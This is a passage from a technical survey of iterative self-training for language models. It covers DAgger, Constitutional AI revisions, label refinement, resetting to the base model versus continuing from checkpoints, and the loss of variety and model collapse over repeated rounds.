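Ross and colleagues compare DAgger with plain imitation, in which the learner trains only on situations that the expert reached. The task lasts $T$ steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and $J$ is the expected total cost. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the learner $\hat\pi$ departs from the expert $\pi^*$ in a situation typical of the expert. Plain imitation then guarantees only

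$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon.$$

The square arises because the learner has $T$ chances to make a first mistake, and that mistake may take it to a state the expert never visited. Its training doesn't cover such states, so it may keep making mistakes for up to $T$ steps. Ross and colleagues note that the bound is tight, meaning that imitation does this badly on some tasks.

For DAgger, the guarantee is

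$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1),$$

for at least one of the policies produced in $N$ rounds, where $N$ must grow roughly in proportion to $uT$. Here $u$ is the largest extra cost that a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The error rate $\epsilon_N$ belongs to the best single policy in hindsight, measured on all the situations that the successive learners reached.

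The proof uses trajectories of $T$ steps in which the learner acts for the first $t$ steps and the expert acts for the rest. Extending the learner's part by one step changes only one action, taken in a state the learner reached. If the learner and expert would act alike there, the cost does not change. If they differ, it rises by at most $u$. Replacing the expert entirely with the learner takes $T$ such extensions, so the learner's cost exceeds the expert's by at most $u \times T$ times the learner's error rate in the states it visits. Training on the data from all the rounds keeps that error rate low, because the average loss of the successive learners approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight, and at least one learner must do as well as the average.

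With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the bound on extra cost for plain imitation is 10. If the expert can recover from any mistake at a cost of 3, the main term of DAgger's bound is 0.3. This comparison somewhat overstates DAgger's advantage, because situations created by a learner's mistakes are probably harder than the expert's, which would make $\epsilon_N$ larger than $\epsilon$. The advantage disappears when mistakes are irreversible, since $u$ can then be as large as $T$. The proof also assumes that the loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single minimum), but a neural network's loss is generally not strongly convex in its weights.

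In the racing game, Ross and colleagues ran 20 rounds with one lap of new data in each. A learner trained only on the expert's laps did not improve with more of them, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no examples of recovering from a mistake. DAgger's learner almost never fell off the track after five rounds, and never after 15. In Super Mario Bros., the learner trained by plain imitation kept getting stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. Learners trained with the iterative methods encountered those situations during training and learned to get out of them.

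A third experiment is closer to text generation. The learner read handwritten words letter by letter, using its own previous guess as a clue to the next letter. Training it with the correct previous letter every time gave 83.6% accuracy, and DAgger raised this to 85.5%. The gain is small, probably because only a small part of the input depended on the learner's earlier guesses.

In a language model, the situation is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. If an oracle returns a complete, clean solution, every partial solution in the training data is free of mistakes, so the model gets no practice in continuing after its own mistakes, as it would with DAgger. An oracle that left the mistake in place and wrote the correct continuation after it would be closer to DAgger.

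### Rewriting from principles and from human feedback

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic trained an assistant to be less harmful without human labels for harm. Training had a supervised stage followed by reinforcement learning. In the supervised stage, the model acted as the oracle and rewrote its own outputs.

Bai and colleagues started with an assistant trained only to be helpful, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's preferences between outputs supply the reward. The assistant answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. It then criticised each reply according to a written principle and revised it accordingly. Each revision could go through the same steps again, with a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. With four revisions of each reply, the 182,831 prompts, 42,496 of them written by people and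 the rest by a model, produced about 731,000 revised replies. To preserve helpfulness, Bai and colleagues also included two ordinary answers to each of 135,296 harmless requests.

The abstract describes fine-tuning "the original model", but the method section shows that the fine-tuning started from a pretrained model, not the assistant that had written the text. This resembles a base-reset loop, but with only one round of fine-tuning, because only the rewriting was repeated.

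Bai and colleagues scored the revisions with reward models. Harmlessness scores rose with each revision, while scores for helpfulness alone fell. They warn that the scores are less reliable at high values. On inspection, the first revision removed most of the harmful content, and later improvements were less obvious. In conversations with crowdworkers, the fine-tuned model was less harmful than the helpful-only assistant but more harmful than an assistant trained by RLHF for both helpfulness and harmlessness. It was less helpful than either. The main purpose of the supervised stage was to bring the model's replies closer to the desired kind, so that reinforcement learning would need less exploration.

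The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally still less harmful than the originals. When Bai and colleagues left out the criticism and asked directly for a revision, small models did worse and large ones did about equally well. Reducing harm therefore did not depend on a correct criticism, as a cautious rewrite can fix many faults at once. A correct criticism probably matters more for fixing a mathematical error.

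In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) had an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 summarise Reddit posts, and annotators described the most important shortcoming of each summary in their own words. The same model then used this feedback to write five refinements of each summary and chose the one that seemed to incorporate it best. Scheurer and colleagues fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters) on up to 5,000 of these refined summaries. Their algorithm is iterative, but the main comparison covers only one round.

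Fine-tuning on the refinements worked as well as or better than fine-tuning on human-written summaries at every dataset size. When the resulting model wrote 64 summaries and a reward model picked the best, human evaluators preferred that summary to a human-written one about 50.8% of the time. This result is partly due to the selection among 64 candidates, not only to the fine-tuning targets.

A side experiment shows how much depends on the oracle. It tested whether models can follow a correction at all, by asking them to remove particular offensive words from a sentence and change nothing else. The largest GPT-3 produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, the 6.7-billion-parameter version 8.2%, and the smallest 1.2%. These models are several years old, but the result suggests that a model needs a certain level of ability before it can correct text without damaging it.

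The other experiment compared ways of choosing among the five refinements. The model's own choice beat a random one in 56% of human comparisons, whereas the longest refinement won 65%. Longer summaries may have covered more of each post, or the evaluators may simply have preferred longer text. In the second case, a loop that optimised for their approval would lengthen its targets whether or not the summaries improved.

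### Replacing a few labels at a time

*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) addresses the case where both the people who write demonstrations and those who judge outputs are unreliable. Its method starts from a data set of flawed demonstrations and uses the judges to repair it.

Each round begins by splitting the data in half and fine-tuning one model on each half. Each model then answers the prompts in the half it did not see, because it would tend to repeat learned mistakes on the prompts it trained on. A judge compares each new answer with the existing target, and the answer it prefers becomes the target. At most 15% of the targets change in a round, and the judge's most confident choices take priority. Finally, a new model trains on the whole revised data set, starting from the base model, which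 makes the method a base-reset iteration.

As the oracle $O(x, y)$, the judge returns $y$ if $y$ beats the current target and otherwise returns the current target. It resembles a filter because it writes no text, but every prompt keeps a target.

Most of the experiments used a small model as the unreliable supervisor of a larger one, for instance a two-billion-parameter model supervising a seven-billion-parameter one. The tasks were school mathematics (GSM8K), database queries, and following instructions while refusing unsafe ones. After one round of fine-tuning on the supervisor's demonstrations, the larger model was more accurate than the supervisor, but much less accurate than it would have been with correct demonstrations. Label refinement improved it further over six rounds in all four settings, while repeated rounds of DPO with the same kind of feedback improved it little or not at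 all.

The improvements are modest. On GSM8K, the seven-billion-parameter model reaches roughly 35% to 39% accuracy with either method. DPO also received favourable treatment. Ye and colleagues gave it only the most confident 15% of the comparisons, because using all of them produced 32% accuracy after one round instead of 36%.

Ye and colleagues attribute DPO's failure to its penalty on KL divergence from the starting model. With unreliable feedback, the penalty must be strong to keep the model from learning the judge's errors, but a strong penalty also prevents the large changes needed to undo what the model learned from flawed demonstrations. Label refinement moved the model further from its starting point, even in one round, without a comparable loss of accuracy. The experiment does not show how much of this is due to restarting from the base model, because DPO also differs in its loss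 function and training data. When both demonstrations and feedback were reliable, DPO worked well and label refinement was unnecessary.

The judge matters even when it is unreliable. When Ye and colleagues replaced the same share of targets without using the judge, performance fell on every task. They argue that the data improve as long as the judge chooses the better answer more than half the time, but this is enough only if new answers are better than existing targets at least as often as they are worse. Suppose the new answer is better for 10% of prompts and worse for 20%. A judge that is right 60% of the time improves 6% of the targets and spoils 8%. It would have to be right more than two-thirds of the time to improve more targets than it spoils, and the required accuracy rises as the targets improve. Replacing targets only when the judge is confident presumably helps to reach that accuracy.

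A smaller study used human supervisors, who had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations and up to a minute for each comparison. Label refinement again outperformed DPO. In both rounds, the workers preferred the model's answer with at least moderate confidence on over 20% of the questions, but they chose the model's answers less often in the second. Either the answers had become harder to judge quickly, or the model was no longer producing enough clearly better ones.

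### Revisions compared with other targets

*Self-Distillation Zero* (He, Kaur et al., 2026) comes closest to comparing distillation, filtering and rewriting under similar conditions. Its first training phase needs only the recorded final answer to each question. The model attempts each of 10,000 questions once and gets about half of them right. It then rewrites each attempt three times, with a cue in the prompt to rephrase a correct solution or start over on a wrong one. Keeping only the revisions that reach the correct answer leaves 6,000 training examples. The answer key determines which cue the model receives, but the model writes all the solutions itself.

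The alternatives were solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, and the model's own correct answers (RFT). Both used 15,000 questions. The scores are average accuracies on eight sets of mathematics and programming problems.

| Training targets | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 49.8% | 41.1% |
| Solutions from DeepSeek-R1 | 50.0% | 42.4% |
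| The model's own correct solutions | 54.3% | 46.7% |
| First attempts followed by correct revisions | 57.6% | 50.3% |

The stronger model's solutions barely helped Qwen on average, and they lowered its score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, from 61.8% to 57.2%. This fits the idea that text unlike a model's own is harder for it to learn from, although the experiment does not separate unfamiliar wording from other differences between the two models' solutions.

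Training on revisions beat training on filtered solutions by 3.3 points for Qwen and 3.6 for Olmo, and cleaner targets do not fully explain the advantage. One part of the loss trains the model to write the revision after seeing the attempt and the cue, and the other trains it to write the attempt, the cue and the revision in sequence. The model therefore learns to notice a failure and start again, rather than to produce the revision directly from the question, which makes its answers much longer. Neither part of the loss worked as well alone. A second phase, which trains the model on-policy to match its own revising behaviour, raised the averages to 60.3% and 51.5% and roughly halved the length of Qwen's answers, so the gain does not depend on long answers.

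Keeping the failed attempt in the example also brings the method closer to DAgger than ordinary rewriting does, because the model trains on what to do after its own mistakes. Before this training, a chance to revise raised Qwen's accuracy on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, by only 1.1 points, even when the prompt revealed whether the first attempt was right. After the first phase, the same chance raised accuracy by 5.0 points.

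## Starting each round from the base model or the last checkpoint

Once a round's targets are ready, developers must choose which weights to train on them. A warm start continues from the previous round's weights, which already reflect much of what the model would learn from the new targets but also carry any damage from earlier rounds. A base-reset loop discards those weights and trains from the base model again. The warm start is plainly better on a single training problem, but in experiments comparing the two, resetting has mostly done better on new problems.

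### A model with one problem

The starting point matters because each round has limited data and training steps. A round usually produces a model somewhere between the starting model and the targets, and that model is usually closer to the targets if the starting model was closer. If every round fitted its targets exactly, the starting point would not affect the loop's outputs on the training prompts. The fine-tuned model would give each output the same probability as the targets do, whichever weights it started from, and the next round would sample from the same distribution.

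The earlier invented example of a halfway fit extends to warm starts. The base model solves one problem 20% of the time, every target is correct, and a round closes half of the gap between its starting success rate and 100%. Let $p_0$ be the base model's success rate, $p_t$ the rate after round $t$, and $\alpha$ the fraction of the gap that a round closes. With resets, every round gives

$$p_t = p_0 + \alpha(1 - p_0),$$

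which is 60% each time. With warm starts,

$$p_t = p_{t-1} + \alpha(1 - p_{t-1}) = 1 - (1 - p_0)(1 - \alpha)^t,$$

which gives 60%, 80% and 90%. If $\alpha = 1$, both loops reach 100% in round one.

Resetting falls behind here only because each round is short. A single round three times as long would also take the base model to 90%, if training kept closing the gap at the same rate. STaR partly makes up for this by making each round 20% longer than the last. If its first 40 steps closed half the gap, three rounds on this schedule would reach 60%, 65% and 71%.

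The same arithmetic applies to side effects, for example if each round also reduces an unrelated ability by 5% of its value at the start of the round.

| Invented example | Base model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained problem, resetting | 20% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Trained problem, resetting with longer rounds | 20% | 60% | 65% | 71% |
| Trained problem, continuing | 20% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
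| Unrelated ability, resetting | 80% | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| Unrelated ability, continuing | 80% | 76% | 72% | 69% |

Resetting limits the harm to one round's worth, although longer rounds would presumably do more of it.

Most importantly, this model omits transfer between problems, which can bring new solutions into the next training set. Suppose the base model solves 30% of the training problems, and fine-tuning it on solutions to a share $c$ of them produces a model that solves $0.3 + 0.6c$. The first fine-tuned model then solves 48%, the second 59% and the third 65%, and the loop levels off at 75%. Each fine-tuned model starts from the same weights, so the improvement comes entirely from the growing set of solved problems.

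The model also assumes that every target is correct and measures success only on the training problem, so a continuing loop might reach 90% by memorising the solution. Two sets of weights can agree on every training prompt and differ on other prompts, so the starting point can affect generalisation even when it doesn't affect the fit.

### The data set as the loop's memory

When each round restarts from the base model, the model can keep an ability from the previous round only by learning it again from the data. In *AutoSFT* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026), for example, language-model agents choose and edit the data for fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small pretrained model. After each round, the agents study the fine-tuned model's failures, revise the data, and train the same base model again. The fine-tuned model's outputs guide these revisions but do not become training targets, so the loop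 resembles iterated SFT on model outputs but is not an instance of it.

The success rate for one tested skill, repeating the user's request word for word, stayed near 40% for eight rounds. In round nine the agents added new examples for this skill, and the rate rose to 75.6% that same round. It stayed between 62% and 80% for the rest of the run, although no later model inherited weights from round nine. For another skill, which involved odd and even numbers of syllables, the agents added examples in three rounds and the success rate remained at zero. A data set can preserve an ability only if the base model can learn it from those examples within a single round.

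This kind of memory also depends on accurate records. In an earlier run, one agent tried to train again on the 34,184 examples it had used in its best round. The set it reassembled was missing 599 of them and included 698 that weren't in the original.

Developers can use a data set to train a different model, but they can't directly reuse weights in a model of a different size. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller PaLM 2-S on solutions that PaLM 2-L had written in its final round of ReST-EM. The smaller model did better with these than with solutions it had generated in its own ReST-EM rounds, probably because the larger model had solved more of the training problems.

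### Replacing or accumulating data

A loop can build a new data set each round, as STaR does, or add to the old one, as DAgger and Goedel-Prover do. Some loops allow both. The *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes how developers repeatedly fine-tuned a language model for phones, identified its failures and generated examples to address them. Each round combined the original data with either additional or replacement examples. The final mixture had 3.16 million samples, including 116,600 from this process.

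Replacing the data each round can lose solutions that were hard to find. Suppose the model solves a difficult problem once by luck, and training on that solution raises its success rate to only 5%. If the next round samples 32 attempts, there is still a 19% chance that all of them fail. The solution would then be lost unless the data set accumulates examples from earlier rounds.

When training data accumulates across rounds, a wrong solution that passes the check in round one stays in every later training set unless someone removes it. The newest outputs, which may be better, also make up a shrinking share of the data. If every round adds the same amount, only an eighth of the data in round eight comes from the latest model. But keeping older outputs can slow the loss of variety that repeated rounds tend to cause.

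The amount of training depends more on which examples each round uses than on which weights it starts from. The table covers eight rounds, each of which adds 1,000 examples and makes one pass through its training set.

| Loop | Examples processed over eight rounds | Passes over round-one data behind the final weights |
|---|---|---|
| Reset, new data only | 8,000 | 0 |
| Reset, all data so far | 36,000 | 1 |
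| Continue, new data only | 8,000 | 1 |
| Continue, all data so far | 36,000 | 8 |

Training from the base model on all the data takes 4.5 times as much compute as continuing from the last checkpoint on new data only. In both cases the final weights have trained once on every example. Restarting from the base model mixes old and new examples, whereas continuing trains on them round by round, so the model may forget the earlier ones. Over $R$ rounds, training compute grows roughly with $R^2$ when retraining on everything and with $R$ when training on new data only. Sampling takes the same amount of compute in all four loops.

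Capping the size of each training set avoids this growth. AutoSFT's pool of candidate examples can expand, but every recipe in a given experiment has the same limit, which ranges from 3 million to 100 million tokens across experiments. At the largest limit, training took about 0.8 hours on eight H800 processors, and He and colleagues estimate that 20 rounds would use about 130 processor-hours, including evaluation. At an assumed $3 per processor-hour, retraining from the base model 20 times would cost about $390, compared with about $1,900 for the language-model calls needed to choose and write the data. Retraining is therefore a minor part of the total cost for a model this small. Training was also the cheaper part of Goedel-Prover's loop.

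### Experiments that compare the two starts

Singh and colleagues compared ReST-EM with ReST, which continues from the last checkpoint each round. They trained PaLM 2-S*, a version of PaLM 2 for programming, on APPS and tested it on new APPS problems and on HumanEval. The two methods performed about equally well on APPS, but ReST-EM did substantially better on HumanEval. This supports their view that continued training ties the model too closely to the training task. But the evidence comes from one model and one training set, and HumanEval, which also consists of programming problems, tests transfer only to a closely related task. Restarting from the base model also didn't fully prevent overfitting, since ReST-EM got worse on both sets of problems after the first round.

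*LLM2LLM* (2024) reports a larger effect with a method that starts from a small set of seed examples and adds synthetic ones each round. Restarting from the pretrained model consistently beat continuing, by up to 9% in accuracy. The paper attributes this to overfitting, because a continuing model trains on the seed examples again every round. After eight rounds, it would have made eight times as many passes over them as a model that restarts. The comparison therefore changes both the starting weights and the number of passes, and continuing might have done better if the seed data had been used less often.

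Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recursive Introspection*, also preferred starting each round from the base model for RISE, their method of teaching a model to correct its own answers over several attempts. In each round the model attempts every training problem, and after a wrong answer it receives a fixed prompt to find the mistake and try again. The training target that follows the failed attempts is either a better answer from a stronger model or the best of 16 candidates from the model itself. Fine-tuning gives more weight to answers that score above the average for their problem. As in DAgger, the learner's own mistakes determine which situations the training data cover.

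RISE improved the models' revisions more than their first attempts. Qu and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on a stronger model's multi-attempt solutions. It then solved 32.9% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt and 39.2% by majority vote over five successive attempts. After two rounds of RISE, these figures rose to 37.3% and 55.0%.

For these rounds, training the base model on the data from all rounds so far worked better than continuing from the last checkpoint. The two methods appear to differ in both the starting weights and the amount of data. Each round collected only one sequence of attempts per problem, so the additional data might account for much of the benefit.

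The RISE experiments also show that a model may learn more or less from another model's attempts than from its own. After one round, Mistral-7B, a stronger model than Llama 2 7B, reached a majority-vote accuracy of 62.7% with Llama 2's attempts and 59.2% with its own. Llama 2 reached 45.2% with Mistral's attempts and 50.7% with its own. Qu and colleagues suspect that a weak model has trouble learning from a stronger one's mistakes.

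*On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019) had already shown that warm starts can harm generalisation in image recognition. Ash and Adams trained ResNets, a type of image-recognition network, on part of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled pictures. Once a network had converged, they continued training it on the whole set. It was less accurate on new pictures than a network trained on the whole set from random weights. The gap was smaller when the first part made up more of the whole. This suggests that a continuing loop may suffer less when successive data sets overlap heavily, but *LLM2LLM* found a sizeable gap even though its data sets shared the same seed examples.

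Ash and Adams also tried many training settings and found that the warm-started ResNets that performed well retained little information from the first stage of training, so good performance seemed to require losing most of it. Their remedy, "shrink and perturb", reduces all the weights by a common factor and adds a little random noise before the next stage. This closed the gap with networks trained from random weights. The counterpart in a fine-tuning loop would be to move the last checkpoint part of the way back to the base model.

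Ash and Adams reset to random weights, which limits the analogy with language models. A base-reset loop returns to a pretrained model, which already contains most of the fine-tuned model's eventual knowledge. Resetting therefore loses much less in a fine-tuning loop, and the CIFAR-10 results do not show how much it would help there.

These four comparisons date from 2019 to 2024 and used models much weaker than current ones. A stricter test on a recent model would use the same data for both loops in each round and tune the number of training steps separately for each loop.

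### Resetting as an experimental control

AutoSFT instead resets so that its agents can attribute a change in score to their changes in the data. If each round continued from the last checkpoint, the models from rounds five and six would differ in both their starting weights and their latest data, and either could cause a change in score. AutoSFT starts every round from the same weights, makes three passes through the data and applies the same token limit, so any two rounds in a comparison differ only in their training examples.

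That attribution is still subject to random variation. In a run of 32 evaluated rounds, the agent happened to use the same recipe in rounds 9 and 15. The score fell from 67.8% to 66.2% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and from 40.0% to 37.5% on IFBench, a similar test. Round 9 had the best scores of the run on both tests and had probably been lucky, so a repeat was likely to score somewhat lower.

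Differences of this size matter when judging AutoSFT's results. Adding an agent that writes new examples raised the best IFEval score from 78.2% to 81.6% and the best IFBench score from 49.0% to 52.0%. The IFBench gain is only slightly larger than the difference between two identical rounds in the earlier run. That run used a smaller token limit, so its variation is only a rough guide. Repeating the same recipe several times would give a better estimate of the variation.

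Resetting also makes it easier to undo the effects of bad data. If a batch of examples turns out to be harmful, developers can delete it and retrain the base model on the rest. When each round starts from the last checkpoint, they would have to go back to a checkpoint from before the batch. Deleting the batch is less effective when the model's own outputs become training targets, because models trained on the batch may have passed on its effects in later data.

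He et al. did not compare resetting to the base model each round with continuing from the last checkpoint. Their results show that resetting is a useful experimental control, but they don't show that it produces the best final model.

### Restarting after reinforcement learning

Some developers use on-policy reinforcement learning to find good outputs, then discard the resulting weights and fine-tune the base model on those outputs. *EvolveSearch* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) repeats this cycle to train a model that answers questions by searching the web.

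Zhang and colleagues divide 80,000 questions into ten equal parts, one for each planned round, and report results for three rounds. In each round, a version of GRPO trains the current model on 8,000 questions, with 16 attempts at each. Half of the reward is for following the required format, and half is for an answer that another language model judges correct. A filter with a threshold of 0.7 keeps only attempts that earn both halves, and from these it selects the one with the most searches for each question. Zhang and colleagues pool the selected attempts with those from earlier rounds, choose the 2,000 with the most searches, and fine-tune the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them. The fine-tuned model begins the next round of reinforcement learning.

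They did this because reinforcement learning on search tasks often stops improving within 100 steps. To test whether restarting helps, they also trained a model with reinforcement learning alone on the same questions. The table gives average accuracy on the four question sets used in training, then on three others.

| Method and test questions | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone, training sets | 74.5% | 74.9% | 73.8% |
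| EvolveSearch, training sets | 74.2% | 75.1% | 76.2% |
| Reinforcement learning alone, other sets | 51.6% | 52.7% | 53.2% |
| EvolveSearch, other sets | 51.5% | 53.6% | 53.7% |

The methods performed almost equally in round one, as expected, since there were presumably no earlier outputs to fine-tune on. By round three, EvolveSearch led by 2.4 points on the question sets used in training, but by only 0.5 points on the others. The 2.4-point lead comes from 2,048 test questions, so each average has a margin of error of just under two points. These results are suggestive but not strong evidence that restarting helps.

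Part of the gain may also reflect the choice of judge. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged the answers in both training and testing. With this judge, EvolveSearch gained 2.0 points on the training question sets between rounds one and three, compared with 0.9 to 1.1 points with three other judges.

Enlarging the fine-tuning set brought no benefit in a separate test. Zhang and colleagues removed the preference for attempts with many searches, fine-tuned on sets of 4,000 to 16,000 attempts, and ran the same reinforcement learning each time. Average accuracy on the training question sets stayed between 75.2% and 75.6%. This supports capping the data instead of retraining on all of it, at least when the pool already contains several thousand good examples.

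DeepSeek used a similar restart on a much larger scale to train DeepSeek-R1 (2025), but only once. After an initial stage of reinforcement learning, it sampled solutions from the resulting model, filtered them, and added data for other tasks, such as writing and answering factual questions. It then went back to DeepSeek-V3-Base, fine-tuned it on the combined data, and ran another stage of reinforcement learning. R1's success shows that this procedure can produce a strong model, but not how well continuing from the earlier checkpoint would have worked.

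In both systems, the new model learns from the discarded weights only through filtered text. Restarting can remove side effects of reinforcement learning that do not appear in the selected outputs. It can also lose abilities that those outputs demonstrate poorly, which the next stage of reinforcement learning then has to rebuild.

### Where continuing has the advantage

Continuing from the last checkpoint did not produce a better final model in any of these comparisons. Its clearest advantage is that it takes less computation, especially when a loop samples often and trains only briefly on each batch. In the one-problem example, three short rounds of continued training reached 90%, while a reset loop would have needed a single round three times as long to match that. A reset loop that samples often would have to repeat that longer training before each new batch of outputs.

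Continuing from the last checkpoint also makes sense when a round produces little new data, because retraining on the whole collection would repeat a lot of work for a small addition. BFS-Prover's DPO rounds, for example, update the current model.

Whether to reset also depends on the model's intended use. ReST and ReST-EM performed about equally well on new APPS problems, and resetting helped only on HumanEval. A developer who needs a model for one narrow task and has many varied training problems for it may therefore lose little by continuing from the last checkpoint. The risk is greater when the training set is small, as in *LLM2LLM*, or when the model must also perform well on tasks outside the training loop.

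## Loss of variety over repeated rounds

Fine-tuning on filtered outputs can make a model more accurate while narrowing the range of correct solutions it gives. Suppose a model solves a quadratic equation by factoring three times out of four and by the general formula otherwise. If it always factors after a few rounds, its accuracy on that equation is unchanged. The lost variety still matters because some equations do not factor neatly, and the loop can train only on solutions that one of its models has sampled.

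### Rare methods missed by chance

In a hypothetical example, a model uses one correct method with probability 2% on a given problem, and all its samples pass the filter. If the model generates 32 samples, the method is missing from that round's targets about half the time (0.98³² ≈ 0.52). When it is missing and the next model fits the targets exactly, the method's probability falls to zero and it cannot be sampled in any later round.

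In the other half of cases, the method makes up 4.2% of the targets on average, more than its original share. Chance therefore moves the method's probability up or down without lowering it on average, but once the probability reaches zero, it stays there.

The starting weights matter if each round moves the model only halfway to the targets, as in the earlier examples. Let $p_t$ be the method's probability after round $t$, and $s_t$ its share of the outputs sampled from that model. Then

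$$p_{t+1} = \tfrac12 p_0 + \tfrac12 s_t \ \text{ (resetting)}, \qquad p_{t+1} = \tfrac12 p_t + \tfrac12 s_t \ \text{ (continuing)}.$$

With resets, a round that misses the method leaves its probability at 1%, however many earlier rounds also missed it. In a continuing loop, successive misses reduce the probability to 1%, 0.5% and 0.25%, which raises the chance of another miss to 52%, 72% and 85%. Resetting keeps pulling the probability back towards 2%. The continuing loop has no such pull, and the method eventually almost disappears in 98% of runs and takes over in the other 2%. Resetting would not give this protection if the model fitted each round's training data exactly.

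An accumulating data set keeps a solution method once it has appeared. If the model continues to use the method 2% of the time, five rounds of 32 samples have only a 4% chance of missing it throughout. RFT keeps one solution for each distinct list of equations, so a method found once gets as much weight as one found 31 times. A cap on solutions per problem, like the one in ReST-EM, balances the data between problems but can reduce variety within each one. If the cap keeps 10 of the 32 solutions at random, the chance of losing the method in a single round rises from 52% to 82%.

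### Low-temperature sampling

Sampling at a low temperature also makes rare outputs rarer, as with answer B in the earlier example. If the model makes a single choice between the 2% method and one alternative, sampling at temperature 0.7 reduces the method's share from 2% to about 0.4%, and 32 samples then have an 88% chance of missing it. The table shows how the method's probability changes when every round samples at 0.7, ignoring random variation.

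| Invented example | Base model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact fit, either starting point | 2% | 0.4% | 0.04% | 0.001% |
| Halfway fit, resetting | 2% | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Halfway fit, continuing | 2% | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.4% |

Resetting doesn't prevent this loss, but it stops the loss from growing much after the first round.

### Easy problems crowd out hard ones

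The training data can also narrow across problems, because the model gets more of its targets from easy problems and none from problems it never solves. Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*. They first fine-tuned four models of seven or eight billion parameters on human solutions to mathematics problems. In each later round, they sampled eight attempts per problem from each model and fine-tuned its original pretrained version on only the correct ones.

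The human data covered every problem, but Llama 2 7B solved only 52.6% of them in its eight attempts, and DeepSeek-Math-7B, the most accurate of the four models, solved 79.8%. Training Llama 3 8B on its own solutions instead of the human ones raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 57.5% to 59.1% but lowered it on the harder MATH problems from 15.0% to 11.7%. The generated data had fewer difficult problems and shorter, more predictable solutions than the human data. This comparison shows that the data became less varied when the models wrote them, but it doesn't measure how much more variety was lost in each round.

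Ding and colleagues then tried several ways of finding solutions to problems that a model got right less than half the time. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B, with accuracy averaged over the three problem sets used in training.

| Source of targets | Samples drawn | Training problems solved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | None | Not applicable | 37.3% |
| Eight attempts per problem | 240,000 | 68.6% | 36.9% |
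| Up to 64 extra attempts on hard problems | 850,000 | 86.4% | 38.2% |
| Up to 128 extra attempts on hard problems | 1,260,000 | 88.7% | 37.6% |
| Final answer as a hint | 310,000 | 98.5% | 38.7% |
| Full human solution as a hint | 290,000 | 99.8% | 39.1% |
| First steps of the human solution as a hint | 320,000 | 90.2% | 41.6% |

Extra unaided attempts used a lot of compute, and going from 64 to 128 attempts solved few additional problems. With hints, the model found solutions using much less compute. The best method solved fewer training problems than the other hints did, so coverage alone does not explain its advantage. Ding and colleagues found that a model shown the full solution tended to skip steps, which may make its reasoning less useful to learn from. A model started partway through a solution still has to work out the rest.

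They also tried adding the human solution whenever a model failed a problem. This improved accuracy for every number of attempts they tested. It helped most with one or two attempts per problem, where the ordinary loop had left three of the four models less accurate than models fine-tuned on human data. Human data are therefore most useful for problems the model cannot yet solve.

The paper also reports gains on three problem sets outside the training data, but its table gives Llama 2 and Mistral identical scores on all three after the initial fine-tuning. This is probably a copying error, and it makes Mistral's gains on those sets impossible to judge.

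### Model collapse and its conditions

Rare outputs also disappear in model collapse, a well-known failure of training on generated data. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, define it as a degenerative process in which each generation's outputs pollute the next generation's training data. In early collapse, the model loses information about rare events. In late collapse, its outbputs bear little resemblance to the original data and often vary much less. Shumailov and colleagues attribute collapse to three sources of error that compound over generations: finite samples, models that cannot represent the true distribution, and imperfect training.

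In theory, finite sampling alone can eliminate variety. If each generation exactly fits a finite sample from the previous one, with no other data added, eventually all samples will be the same output and will remain so in every later generation. The probability that a given output is the one left equals its original probability. If a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution is repeatedly fitted in the same way, its variance shrinks to zero.

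Variety can take a long time to disappear when the data set is large. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) finds that the number of generations needed to forget a word grows roughly in proportion to its count in the original corpus. A common word would therefore survive for many generations. A solution method that appears only once among 32 samples could disappear much sooner, even within a few rounds.

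Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model with 125 million parameters, on text from Wikipedia. Each fine-tuned model generated continuations of the original passages, and these became the next generation's training data. Every generation started from a pretrained model, so the experiment is close to a base-reset iteration, but it did not filter the generated text. The models generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so favours common wording.

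When the later generations used no original data, perplexity on real text rose from about 20 to 28. When each generation kept a random 10% of the original data, performance degraded only slightly. Resetting the weights was therefore not enough to prevent the decline. The later models still predicted the text far better than the pretrained model, which had a perplexity of 115.

The models increasingly produced text to which the first fine-tuned model would have assigned high probability, which is the expected loss of variety. They also began to generate sequences that the first model would almost never have produced. By the ninth generation, a continuation of a passage about church towers had become a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. A correctness check would remove many such errors, but it could not restore the rare outputs that had disappeared.

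### Keeping the original data

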